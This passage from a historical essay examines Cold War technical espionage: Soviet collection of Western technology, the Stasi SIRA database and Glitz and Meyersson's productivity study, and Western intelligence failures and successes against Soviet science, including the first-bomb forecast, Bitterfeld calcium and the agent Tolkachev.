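|---|---|---|
| Agents inside firms | Manfred Rotsch, a head of planning at the West German aircraft maker Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm, spied for the KGB from 1967 to 1984 | An employee willing to spy |
| Scientific conferences | The International Radar Conference yielded circuit designs for satellite radars | A place at the conference |
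| Document services and databases | NASA reports covered virtually every aspect of the space shuttle | The means to order or search |
| Universities and exchanges | Soviet planners listed universities that worked on alloys, aerodynamics and lasers | A visa or a contact |
| Illegal trade | Dealers supplied embargoed computers and machines for making chips | A dishonest dealer and false paperwork |

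About 90% of the roughly 100,000 documents that collectors sent home each year were unclassified, although companies or governments restricted some of those. NASA's reports and contractor studies were the Soviet Union's most important source of unclassified aerospace material. They covered the American shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and engines, and the Department of Defense believed they saved the Soviets years of work on their own similar shuttle. An office of the US Commerce Department also distributed papers on the design and testing of American weapons, including the F-15 fighter and the Sidewinder missile.

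Intelligence services supplied most of the important material. The Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which collected mainly in the open, met about 20% of all fulfilled requirements but only about 5% of the most significant ones. Soviet estimates for individual cases fit this pattern. Material from seven scientific conferences together saved about 100 man-years of work, while the F-18 documents saved more than a thousand.

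The intelligence services' 90% share of the most significant requirements overstates the role of secret agents, however, because KGB and GRU officers also used open sources. They had collected the material from all seven conferences, and Soviet evaluators ranked some of it among their most significant acquisitions. The share of material under government control is a better measure of the agents' role. Roughly 70% of the most significant documents and hardware were probably classified, embargoed or otherwise controlled by a government. The other 30% or so apparently were not, though companies may have kept some of them secret.

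Openness also helped the spies themselves. The Soviets regarded American defence contractors as difficult targets, and the department thought East European services had possibly done better against them. People saw a Pole or a Czechoslovak as less of a threat than a Russian, and some East Europeans faced looser travel restrictions in the United States. This is fairly good evidence that contact mattered, because the services that could move more freely seem to have had more success.

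Soviet agencies ran a separate trade programme to buy equipment in bulk for production lines, whereas the VPK mostly wanted single items for engineers to study or copy. From the early 1970s to the early 1980s, the trade programme acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment for making microelectronics. Some purchases were legal, including hundreds of tons of high-grade silicon, whose export the West did not control until 1980. Others went through more than 300 trading firms in over 30 countries.

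Richard Mueller, a West German dealer, at one time had more than 75 firms in Europe and the United States. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he bought seven large VAX computers in the United States for dummy companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way to the Soviet Union. Dealers like Mueller worked for a fee or commission and often made their deals in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. Counterintelligence officers looking for a recruited agent could easily miss them, and the department thought customs enforcement might work better.

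The department estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and it attributed most of the change to this equipment. If that is right, buying machines did more to narrow the gap than any single spy. But the department did not explain how it had measured the lead, and this finding was its strongest argument for the export controls it wanted.

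### Copying IBM

In computing, copying could both help a follower and keep it behind. Soviet bloc engineers built a family of computers called Ryad by copying the architecture of IBM's 360 and 370 machines. A computer's architecture includes the instructions and data formats that its programs rely on, so a faithful copy can run software written for the original.

East German specialists had taken apart and copied an IBM 360 by 1970, according to Macrakis, and by 1973 the Dresden firm Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year. IBM had announced the 360 in 1964 and its successor, the 370, in 1970. In the mid-1970s the Soviet radio industry ministry asked the KGB for documents on three models of the 370, including operating system data from 1974 or later, and for information about IBM's next projects.

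The approach extended to chips. The Department of Defense traced most Soviet integrated circuits to Western originals. One Soviet microprocessor, the KR580IK80A, was a modified version of Intel's 8080A and kept the American part number almost intact in its name.

American analysts expected chips to become harder to copy as they grew more complex. An engineer would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they worked together and master the manufacturing process. Tracing the connections takes patience and good instruments, but the other tasks need much of the knowledge that produced the original. The analysts thought Soviet basic science was sound but that the Soviets were weak at turning advanced designs into something factories could make in quantity. They predicted that the gap in microelectronics would start to widen again.

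### Vetrov and the American deception

Much of this detail probably came from Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in the KGB's technology directorate who evaluated the material that its officers abroad sent home. He volunteered to spy for France, whose security service gave him the code name "Farewell", and he began passing it documents in 1981. The 1985 white paper did not mention him, and its only account of its sources was that the United States and its allies had obtained the information directly. Vetrov's job would explain its contents, since an evaluator could see what engineers had ordered, what they had received and what they thought of it. The VPK's central lists made collection efficient, but they also allowed one disloyal official to expose the whole programme. (Other Western agents in the Soviet Union come later.)

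The CIA could see from the lists what the Soviet Union would try to steal next. Weiss writes that in January 1982 he suggested to the agency's director, William Casey, that the United States supply some of the listed items with hidden faults. American companies helped to prepare these items. By his account, faulty chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines in a gas pipeline, and defective plans in chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence.

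Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then also distrust the genuine material they had stolen. The atomic spies' reports had been easier to check because Fuchs and Hall described the same bomb independently. With 100,000 documents arriving each year, Soviet evaluators could not expect a second source for each one.

How much damage the deception did is unclear. Weiss, who proposed it, listed its successes, but the Soviet side has not confirmed them. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in his memoirs that doctored software caused a huge pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982, but this is also unconfirmed. The deception began too late to distort the Soviet figures for 1976–80, but it may have spoiled some of the acquisitions that Soviet managers reported as successes in the early 1980s.

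Vetrov went to prison in 1982 for a killing unconnected with his spying, and the Soviet authorities later executed him for treason. His information helped Western governments identify Soviet technology collectors. In 1983, 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials, many of them with trade ministry posts. The expulsions from France broke up one of the KGB's largest groups of technology officers abroad.

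### How reliable the Soviet figures are

Soviet ministries calculated the savings themselves, and they had reasons to exaggerate. A manager who reported a large saving looked efficient and strengthened his case for more Western equipment. Collectors also wanted credit. The Department of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate such figures but still judged these conservative, because they covered only part of the material, counted a recurring saving only once and probably left out capital costs. Those omissions would lower the total, but they do not show that the managers estimated the rest honestly.

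The white paper's American publishers had good reason to choose striking examples, because it ended by calling for tighter export controls and closer cooperation between Western customs services. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, released it in September 1985, and thousands of copies went to defence contractors and foreign governments. The CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, then the agency's head of analysis, sent copies to a Senate aide and to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and told them that they might "find the graphics and style familiar" (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985).

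Some of the headline numbers are also vague. The department counted virtually every Soviet military research project in the early 1980s, more than 5,000 a year, as benefiting from Western technology, but for most of them the benefit was an unspecified rise in "technical level". Its narrower counts are more useful. About 100 projects a year changed their technical approach or improved a manufacturing process, several hundred new ones began, and more than 1,000 skipped or shortened a stage.

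The department's conversions of savings into labour are also rough. It equated savings of almost half a billion rubles with over 100,000 man-years of research, or about 5,000 rubles per man-year. At that rate, the 35 million rubles saved on the F-18 radar would equal about 7,000 man-years, but the department's figure was just over a thousand.

The research savings that Soviet ministries reported are not enough to judge whether the programme was worthwhile. The ministries reported savings of 1.4 billion rubles for 1976–80, while the VPK's purchasing fund would have come to about 2.5 billion rubles over the same five years. This suggests the programme lost money, but the comparison makes it look worse than it was, because the fund was a limit on spending rather than the amount spent, and a working radar is worth more to an air force than the salaries of the people who would otherwise have designed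 it.

The totals for items collected and used are more trustworthy than the figures for savings, because officials had less room for judgement when they counted documents. Some of the counts also suited neither the Soviet managers nor the American publishers, such as the 80% of documents that Soviet industry did not use.

### East Germany's files

East German industry offers a better test, because economists can compare the flow of stolen information with later changes in productivity. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch logged scientific and technical information in a database called SIRA, which survived largely by luck. Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson matched its records with industrial statistics. They published the final results in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), and a 2017 working paper of the same title describes the data and method in detail.

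The database held 189,725 pieces of information received between 1968 and 1989. The working paper counted 2,968 sources, half of whom supplied no more than about four items each. According to the list in the online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson's *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, the 20 most productive sources supplied over 42,000 items, or 22% of the total. "Froebel", who worked in the East German embassy in Washington, supplied the most, with 5,344 items.

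SIRA contained only code names. In 1992, a spy walked into the US embassy in Warsaw and offered to sell the key to the real names. The CIA paid $75,000 for it, according to Physics Today's *The Stasi spies in science* (2009).

The Stasi ran its own version of the VPK cycle. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann, the head of the optics and electronics firm Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, which could hold about a million bits. The Stasi gave the application a number that identified the firm and the year the request was due. In May and June 1988, a source called "Zelter" delivered information on manufacturing complex circuits and a sample memory chip. In September, a source called "Joker" supplied the technology for the one-megabit chip. The files record the request as partly fulfilled. The Stasi and Zeiss worked so closely together that the Stasi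 opened a branch office at the firm.

When an item arrived, a Stasi evaluator described it with keywords such as "microelectronics", "epoxy resin" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. An item with the keywords "surface coating", "painting robot" and "automobile manufacturing", for example, would count towards motor vehicles. In this way they placed 151,627 items in at least one sector. About 100,000 related to computers, electronics and office machines, and chemicals came next with about 33,000.

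### What the spying did for productivity

Glitz and Meyersson measured technical level by total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In each sector they asked whether East Germany caught up faster with West Germany after receiving more stolen information. Their main equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

Δ ln(A_W / A_E) = ρ(S / Y) + ηP − θ ln(A_W / A_E) + λ + π + ε

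- A_W and A_E are West and East German productivity in a sector. The left-hand side is the change in the gap between them over the next three years, and a negative value means that the East was catching up.
- S is the number of items on that sector that the Stasi received over the previous three years, and Y is the sector's East German output in millions of euros. Dividing by Y stops large industries from dominating the results.
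- P is the difference between West and East German patent applications, relative to output. It stands in for ordinary research and development, for which no consistent figures exist.
- The logarithm on the right is the gap at the start of the period. It allows for the tendency of industries that are further behind to catch up faster.
- λ is a constant for each sector, π is a constant for each period, and ε is whatever the equation does not explain.

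The published estimate of ρ, the coefficient that measures the effect of espionage, is −0.052. If a sector that produced goods worth 100 million euros a year received 100 more items than usual over three years, the equation predicts that its productivity gap with West Germany would be about 5% smaller three years later than otherwise.

This correlation does not prove that the spying raised productivity. A chart from the study, reproduced in the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020), shows East German microcomputer production rising along with the number of items about Intel and other microprocessors. The stolen information may have helped factories make computers, but managers who already planned to make more computers would also have ordered more information about chips. The government might also have sent its spies after the technology of industries it expected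 to grow.

Glitz and Meyersson tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which change the supply of information for reasons unrelated to how a sector was expected to perform. One instrument used only informants already active in 1970. The Stasi had recruited them before the period under study, so it could not have placed them in response to later events. For example, an engineer recruited at an electronics firm in the 1960s would keep sending electronics documents regardless of what East German planners wanted in 1980.

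The study's other instrument used informants who stopped reporting. If a productive source in the chemical industry retired or lost his job, East German chemical firms received less information for a reason that probably had nothing to do with their prospects. If espionage helped these firms, their productivity should then have fallen.

Both instruments gave larger effects than the main estimate, −0.072 using the old informants and −0.120 using the departures, but the online appendix to Glitz and Meyersson shows that the statistical evidence for them is weaker. Because there were only 16 sectors, the economists used a statistical test suited to small numbers of groups. For both instruments, the probability of finding effects this large by chance was about 15%, compared with about 1% for the main estimate. Researchers usually want 5% or less. When the economists measured changes over one year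 instead of three, the estimate based on departures also changed sign, and over five years this instrument was too weak to be informative.

The results also depend heavily on electronics. When Glitz and Meyersson left that sector out and measured output per worker rather than total factor productivity, the main estimate shrank from −0.039 to −0.025, which is hard to distinguish from zero. This is not surprising, since the Stasi concentrated on electronics, but it makes the study weaker evidence about industries such as furniture or food.

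The working paper also included placebo tests, which check for an effect where none should exist. East German spying should not have helped other developed countries catch up with West Germany. If it appeared to, the reason would probably be that West German growth had slowed in the sectors that attracted the most spying. Glitz and Meyersson found no such effect, which makes it more likely that the stolen information was helping East German industry.

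In their published study, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. The American Economic Association described the same result as espionage having raised productivity by about 15%, and put the gain at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The Stasi's science and technology section had only about 260 full-time staff in 1988, so even a much smaller gain would have covered its costs.

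The working paper's estimate was much smaller. It put the average West German productivity lead at 189% in 1989 and calculated that the lead would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without spying, which would lower the East-to-West ratio by only about 2%. The main coefficient barely changed between the two versions (it was −0.049 in 2017), so most of the difference probably comes from how the economists simulated East Germany without spying. The published figure is the best available, but it is less certain than its precision suggests.

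The published study found that the gains came mainly from relatively few high-quality pieces of information. The Soviet evaluators' ratings suggest something similar, since they rated at most a tenth of fulfilled requirements as the most significant. The study also found that the gains were largest in sectors already close to the West German level. Those sectors were more likely to have the engineers and machines needed to use a stolen design.

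### Whether the programme failed

Macrakis judged the same espionage a failure. Science and engineering depend on people sharing what they know, and she argues that the secrecy around stolen technology prevented this. East Germany also put more and more money into stealing and copying technology, and its own research suffered.

The one-megabit chip is her best example. Copying had worked well enough for the IBM 360, but by the time Zeiss obtained samples and documents for the chip in 1988, Japanese firms had been selling one-megabit chips for about two years. Zeiss made working examples that September but never managed to mass-produce them. American analysts had predicted the same difficulty for Soviet chip makers three years earlier.

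Glitz and Meyersson describe the programme as a success, but their disagreement with Macrakis is smaller than it sounds. They compare East Germany with what it would have been without spying, whereas Macrakis compares it with its leaders' ambition to be a world power in computing, so they can both be right. A West German lead of 189% means that East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level. Subtracting the estimated effect of spying, 13.3% of East German productivity, lowers that to 30%. The spying may have been very profitable, but it left East Germany about as far from overtaking the West as before. Macrakis welcomed the study and told the journal *Science*, in remarks that Georgia Tech republished, that it had quantified what she had already shown in words.

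The economists also found evidence for her point about research. In the working paper, sectors that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Meyersson told *Science*, in an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, that espionage was "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

Lost research would have offset part of the gain, but probably only a small part over the periods Glitz and Meyersson studied. When they estimated the effect of espionage without holding patents constant, so that any harm to East German research would count against it, the coefficient moved only from −0.046 to −0.039. But their equation measures effects over only three years. A laboratory that stops doing original work may lose its best people and its research habits over ten or twenty years, and their estimate would miss most of that damage.

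## Why Western spies rarely got inside Soviet science

While Soviet and East German officers sent home thousands of documents, American and British services had almost nobody inside Soviet laboratories. Gordin writes in Asterisk that the Americans had no agents in the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. Soviet security explains much of this, but not the best-documented American failure, the forecast of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The analysts making that forecast had good evidence from a spy and did not believe what it implied.

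### Closed cities and the end of publication

Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet government founded ten closed cities to make nuclear weapons. The cities did not appear on maps, and officials referred to each by the name of a nearby town and a number. The weapons laboratory at Sarov, for example, was Arzamas-16. According to Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Sarov covered 232 square kilometres behind a double fence, and armed guards patrolled more fences around the laboratories inside. Residents of a zone beyond the perimeter needed permits, and strangers could not stay there overnight or pick mushrooms.

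Secrecy also affected where the Soviets built factories. In November 1945 Kurchatov warned Beria that cooling towers at the proposed site for the first plutonium plant would give off clouds of steam. Kurchatov urged him to build the plant next to a lake instead, in a part of the Urals with so many similar lakes that a pilot could not use one as a landmark.

Los Alamos had fences too, but its scientists could go home on leave, as Hall did when he volunteered to the KGB. A Soviet physicist who wanted to share secrets with the Americans would have had great difficulty contacting one. Residents of the Soviet cities could at first leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency, and a security director had to approve each trip. Censors read their letters, and they could not make personal telephone calls to the outside. It was 1957 before all residents got passes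 to go out for a day whenever they liked.

Even an agent inside a plant might have learned little. Mikhail Gladyshev ran the workshop that purified plutonium. He recalled that his staff put the paste in a box and passed it on without knowing how much plutonium it contained, a figure Western analysts wanted more than almost any other.

The builders were a bigger risk, because many of them were prisoners who would eventually be released. More than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site in late 1947. The KGB tried not to send anyone whose sentence would end within three years, and afterwards it moved the prisoners to remote camps in the north.

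American analysts, many of them physicists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, had expected to follow Soviet work mainly through published papers rather than spies, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). But Soviet scientists had stopped discussing nuclear research openly when the war began. By March 1948, CIA officers abroad were reporting that no useful scientific information of any kind was coming out of the country.

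A few clues did get into print, but readers needed inside help to recognize them. In 1947 and 1948 the chemist Dmitriy Petrov published papers on porous metal catalysts. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* recounts that a scientist who had worked for Petrov defected in 1949 and described the same method as a way to make membranes for separating uranium isotopes.

### Agents sent across the border

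From 1949 the CIA tried to put its own agents into the Soviet Union. In a programme code-named REDSOX, it recruited Soviet émigrés, trained them in West Germany and dropped most of them by parachute. According to the Mary Ferrell Foundation, which publishes declassified records, planners expected Stalin's rule to produce a resistance movement like those in Nazi-occupied Europe.

Nearly all the agents were lost. A CIA cable records that the agency sent 18 in 1952 and counted 16 as casualties. Over the next two years, one of the lost men radioed a few messages, using signals to warn headquarters that his captors were controlling him. In April 1953 Soviet forces caught four agents, probably within 48 hours of their landing, according to a CIA inquiry. Another CIA document records that the Soviet government announced the arrests a month later and described the whole operation, from recruitment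 to dispatch. Military Heritage Tourism's *US CIA operations in Latvia* counts at least 85 agents who went in and three who came back, one of whom the CIA suspected of working for the other side.

The agency recruited many of these agents through émigré organizations, which the Soviet services had already penetrated. An account that FOIA Research quotes describes the evidence of this as "staggeringly convincing" and calls it astonishing that the CIA and Britain's MI6 went ahead.

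Even a parachutist who stayed free would have had little chance of learning scientific secrets. A man with forged papers could watch an airfield, but he couldn't get a job in a closed city, where the KGB investigated everyone it let in. REDSOX's failure is therefore good evidence of how well the Soviet state controlled its territory, but weaker evidence about whether Soviet scientists were willing to talk.

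Some Soviet officials were willing to spy for the West. The CIA's internal history *The Illegal Border-Crossing Program* (1971) describes a Soviet major in Dresden, probably named Ryabov, who reported to the agency from 1947 to 1949. His German girlfriend carried his messages to West Berlin, and the CIA rated his reports during the Berlin blockade as outstanding. In December 1949 the Soviet army transferred him to Moscow. The CIA heard that he had arrived safely, but it lost contact with him because it had no way to communicate with an agent there. By 1952 the agency was concentrating on Soviet officials abroad, above all in Austria and Germany. A CIA paper from that year proposed finding out which restaurants they liked and who their mistresses were.

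### Forecasting the first Soviet bomb

American analysts had no agent in the Soviet bomb programme, so they had to estimate when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Steury and Lowenhaupt give the analysts' successive forecasts.

| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| 1 June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
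| 15 December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 1 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these estimates. Steury writes that the analysts' forecasts had become "more precise but less accurate".

Access to classified information did not improve American forecasts of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb. Gordin finds that the Americans with the most access tended to give the longest forecasts. General Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. He knew, as most people did not, that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before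 the war, and it turned out to be fairly common.

The CIA's analysts used the timetable of the American project to estimate when the Soviets would have a bomb. Steury thinks this was a mistake because the Soviets had advantages the Americans had lacked, including the Smyth Report, German scientists, spies and the certainty that a bomb would work. In July 1950, more than five months after Fuchs had confessed, the analysts still believed that Soviet espionage in the Manhattan Project had not helped the Soviet programme.

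The American timetable seems to have been a better guide than Steury allows. In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had only just reached the stage of the first American reactor. Adding the 31 months that the Americans took to get from there to a bomb gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit". But the Soviet reactor had started six months earlier than they thought, and counting 31 months from its actual start gives July 1949, one month before the Soviet test.

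The method would have worked almost perfectly if the analysts had known when the reactor started and had treated the result as likely. Instead they treated that result as the worst case and put the probable date more than three years later, mainly because they thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium.

### The calcium from Bitterfeld

The best evidence against a uranium shortage came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 an engineer from the plant volunteered in Berlin that it had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day for the Soviet Union. The CIA scientist Lowenhaupt describes in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium* how he and his colleagues worked out what the calcium was for.

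Western intelligence agencies already knew that a German firm, Auergesellschaft, had used calcium to make uranium metal during the war, and that its chief uranium expert, Nikolaus Riehl, had gone to the Soviet Union with his team. The early stages of processing produce a uranium compound, such as an oxide or fluoride. Heating it with calcium removes the oxygen or fluorine and leaves the metal.

The Americans and the British then interviewed engineers who had left Bitterfeld. By January 1947 they knew that the Soviets wanted 30 tons of calcium a month and that the plant would have to distil it to make it pure enough. They checked whether the calcium could be meant for a non-nuclear use. Wartime Germany had used about 5 tons a month of much less pure calcium in radio tubes, and American firms made only 3 to 5 tons a year for non-nuclear purposes. An American uranium specialist explained that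 the Soviets needed such purity because traces of boron and some other elements absorb neutrons and would stop the reaction if they got into the uranium.

In mid-1947 the CIA found a source inside the plant who had access to its records. He supplied a document showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow where Riehl was working. British intelligence already knew that uranium ore was going there. An American laboratory tested samples of the calcium and found it pure enough for reactors. MI6 also had an agent at Bitterfeld, who supplied monthly figures listing each box shipped. Lowenhaupt says that by 1948 the British and Americans knew as much about this operation as the Soviets did.

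Producing uranium takes two calcium atoms for each uranium atom, and a uranium atom weighs about six times as much as a calcium atom, so a ton of calcium could in theory produce three tons of uranium. The analysts' figures implied a yield of about two tons in practice, so 30 tons of calcium a month could produce 60 tons of uranium, or 720 tons a year. That was enough to fill two large American-type reactors and run them for a year.

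From pre-war surveys, the analysts believed that the Soviets had 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium still in the ground, enough for less than four years at that rate. In June 1947 they wrote that the ore could not support such a large project and that the programme was "not proceeding well", rather than concluding that the Soviet Union had found more ore. By then the Soviets were already mining uranium in the Urals that Western geologists did not know about.

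Lowenhaupt blames "hubris", including his own. Steury suggests that analysts trained as scientists trusted geological data more than spies' reports. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained about "the almost total failure of conventional intelligence". He meant estimates of Soviet uranium based entirely on geology.

Even if the analysts had believed the calcium figures, however, they would not necessarily have got the date right. The figures showed how large the Soviet programme would become, but a large programme does not always succeed early. The analysts had inferred from the calcium that the Soviets were building two reactors with a total of 500 megawatts, whereas the first Soviet production reactor had only 100. But the calcium did undermine their main reason for expecting a delay until 1953.

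The Bitterfeld files also contained a clue to when the first Soviet reactor started. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the plant purity standards calculated from theory, and in February 1947 they replaced them with more realistic ones. Lowenhaupt later realized that the new standards resulted from the reactor's start-up in December. At the time, his group attributed them to experiments with a small mock-up, so it guessed a start date six months too late.

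MI6 and the CIA also planned to use their access for sabotage. In 1948 they prepared boron enriched in its most neutron-absorbing form for the British agent to slip into the calcium, in amounts so small that the Soviets might take it for ordinary contamination. The plan resembled Weiss's 1982 proposal for faulty chips. The agent refused to add enough boron because he feared being caught at the plant, and the Soviet test then made the scheme pointless.

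Soviet secrecy was clearly not the only cause of the failed forecast. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, Houghton (2013) blames the United States for dismantling its wartime atomic intelligence system, which had correctly found that Germany was far from a bomb, and then rebuilding it without urgency. Steury's figures support him, since none of the roughly 80 estimates that the CIA's analytical office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. Houghton's comparison with Germany is less fair, because American investigators found the decisive evidence there in papers in Strasbourg after Allied armies had captured the city, and nobody could search a Soviet laboratory that way.

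### What the German scientists knew

The Germans in the Soviet programme were another possible source for Western spies. By the end of 1945 well over a hundred German technicians were working on it, in groups under leading scientists such as Riehl and the Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz. At first Soviet controls on them were loose. Adolf Krebs, a physicist, visited Elektrostal for a job interview and learned that Riehl was producing uranium in quantity. He turned down the job, and the Soviets let him go home to East Germany. He promptly fled to the West. After three more scientists did much the same, the Soviets stopped telling East Germans anything about the programme.

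Western intelligence could still read the scientists' letters to their families. Soviet censors cut anything technical, and every letter carried the same Moscow post-box number, but the writers could describe the weather. In 1951 British analysts compared about a dozen of these descriptions with Soviet weather charts, and only part of the Urals fitted them all. One man had also described his journey there, and the analysts used railway timetables to place his group within about 20 miles of Kyshtym, the site of the reactor that had made the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

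The Soviets knew that the Germans would talk once they went home, so they moved them to harmless work for two or three years before releasing them. The last of the atomic scientists reached East Germany in April 1955. In Operation Dragon, British and American officers tried to persuade them to defect. Hertz and several other leaders refused, but many of their staff agreed. Riehl defected when he learned that he could not keep the money from his Stalin Prize.

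These defectors described the uranium works at Elektrostal and the nickel membranes that the Soviets used to separate isotopes. Their mathematical theory of separation looked familiar to the Americans, who compared it with Fuchs's wartime papers and found the same symbols and formulas. The Soviets had evidently passed his work to the Germans.

The CIA concluded that the German scientists had "greatly accelerated" Soviet nuclear research, according to *CIA Debriefed Soviet H-Bomb Eye-Witness in 1957* (Burr, 2018). That judgement may overstate their contribution, because it rested entirely on the scientists' accounts of their own work. They had taken no direct part in designing weapons.

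Returning prisoners of war usually knew less. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reproduces a report from 1949 on a rumoured atomic plant near Tashkent. The source, a repatriated prisoner, gave the length of the buildings and the height of the electrified fence but could not say what the plant made. (It was heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons down.)

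Even the scientists could describe only what they had seen before they left. The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe had worked on Soviet centrifuges, spinning machines that separate uranium isotopes far more efficiently than membranes do. When he patented a design in the West, Soviet officials decided not to protest because that would have revealed they were still working on centrifuges. They opened a pilot plant in 1957 and had a full industrial one running by 1964. That July, American analysts judged that the Soviets were unlikely to be making much enriched uranium with centrifuges. Bukharin says the Soviet Union kept the secret for more than 30 years, which meant it could not patent its own invention abroad.

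### Popov, Penkovsky and Tolkachev

The CIA's three best-known agents inside the Soviet military establishment were two GRU officers and an engineer. Pyotr Popov, a GRU officer stationed in Vienna, made contact at the start of 1953 by leaving a note in an American diplomat's car. Over the next six years he supplied army manuals, details of Soviet units and weapons, and the names of GRU officers and agents in the West. For much of that time he was the agency's most important source on the Soviet armed forces, but he had no direct access to research. The KGB arrested him in 1959, and he was executed the following year. Accounts differ on whether the KGB found him through a letter that a CIA officer posted to him inside the Soviet Union by mistake or through George Blake, a British intelligence officer who was spying for the KGB.

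In Moscow in 1960, Oleg Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, volunteered to spy for the West. He gave letters to two American students and to British and Canadian businessmen before one of the businessmen, Greville Wynne, put him in touch with British and American intelligence. Royden (2003) writes in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* that Penkovsky travelled abroad with Soviet delegations and that his long meetings with his handlers all took place in the West. In a little over a year he passed on Soviet military plans and information on how the army deployed and operated its missiles, which Royden calls critical to the United States in the Cuban missile crisis. Bukharin writes that the KGB found him by watching British and Canadian diplomats. The CIA realized on 2 November 1962 that it had almost certainly lost him, according to Weapons and Warfare.

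Adolf Tolkachev, a senior designer at a Moscow institute that developed radars for military aircraft, came closest to being the West's equivalent of Klaus Fuchs. In January 1977 he handed a note to an American at a petrol station, who happened to be the CIA's chief in Moscow. CIA headquarters refused to let its officers respond because Tolkachev's notes did not say who he was, and the KGB often sent false volunteers to identify American intelligence officers and have them expelled. He kept trying for more than a year, until he gave his name in March 1978 and attached 11 pages of notes, most of them on military aircraft research.

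For the next few years Tolkachev photographed secret documents at home during his lunch hour, with a camera clamped to the back of a chair. In December 1979 his institute began to hold the building pass of anyone who borrowed secret documents, so he could no longer take them home. For two months he photographed them in the men's toilet with miniature cameras. The institute then dropped the rule because its female employees had complained that they could not go shopping at lunchtime.

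Tolkachev gave the CIA hundreds of rolls of film on radars, missiles and other weapons, some not yet in service. One senior military reader thought technical collection would not have produced such details for many years, if ever. In May 1979 military officials said his material had already saved them "up to five years of R&D time". Soviet officials claimed the same saving from the F-18 radar documents. Neither figure is precise, and both came from people who wanted more of the same material, but they suggest that a well-placed agent in a radar laboratory was about as valuable to the country ahead in the technology as to the one behind. The Americans used Tolkachev's material to learn what their own aircraft would have to defeat, rather than to copy Soviet radars.

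The KGB arrested Tolkachev on 9 June 1985, and he was executed the next year. The CIA had trained Edward Lee Howard to take over the case in Moscow but dismissed him before he got there, and he gave Tolkachev's identity to the KGB, according to The Cipher Brief. The CIA later learned that another of its officers, Aldrich Ames, had also betrayed Tolkachev (CIA, 2008).

Popov, Penkovsky and Tolkachev all volunteered, as Vetrov did to the French. No Western officer had to find them, but contact between the two societies still mattered because a volunteer had to reach a foreigner. Popov was stationed in Vienna, and Penkovsky met foreign visitors in Moscow. Tolkachev lived about 400 metres from the American embassy, yet he still spent hours walking the streets looking for diplomatic cars, which a physicist in the closed city of Sarov could not have done.

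The KGB may have caught other volunteers early. Its annual report for 1967 describes several Soviet citizens who had contacted foreigners to pass on secrets, including a technician from the nuclear weapons ministry. The KGB found them by watching foreigners under suspicion, who were few enough to follow closely. False volunteers also helped the KGB, because they made the CIA so cautious that it nearly turned Tolkachev away.

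Soviet surveillance never caught Tolkachev, however, even though he met CIA officers in Moscow more than 20 times. He was betrayed by two Americans. The British agent at Bitterfeld had also been at risk of betrayal, because two Soviet spies, Kim Philby and Donald Maclean, worked in Washington on intelligence and atomic policy. The KGB's sources in the West therefore helped it protect Soviet secrets as well as steal Western ones.

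## How the United States turned to aircraft, satellites and other sensors

American analysts had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, and the United States learned of it from dust an aircraft collected over the Pacific. Over the next 12 years the United States came to depend on instruments for most of what it knew about Soviet weapons. Balloons, aircraft and satellites carried cameras over a country that agents could hardly enter, and the pictures ended two American scares about Soviet strength.

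### Radioactive dust over the Pacific

On 3 September 1949, five days after the test, a US Air Force weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying filters that trapped particles from the air. After it landed, technicians ran a Geiger counter over the filters and found radioactivity. Burr (2009) writes that this was the 112th alert from the Air Force's detection system. Earthquakes and other natural events had caused the first 111.

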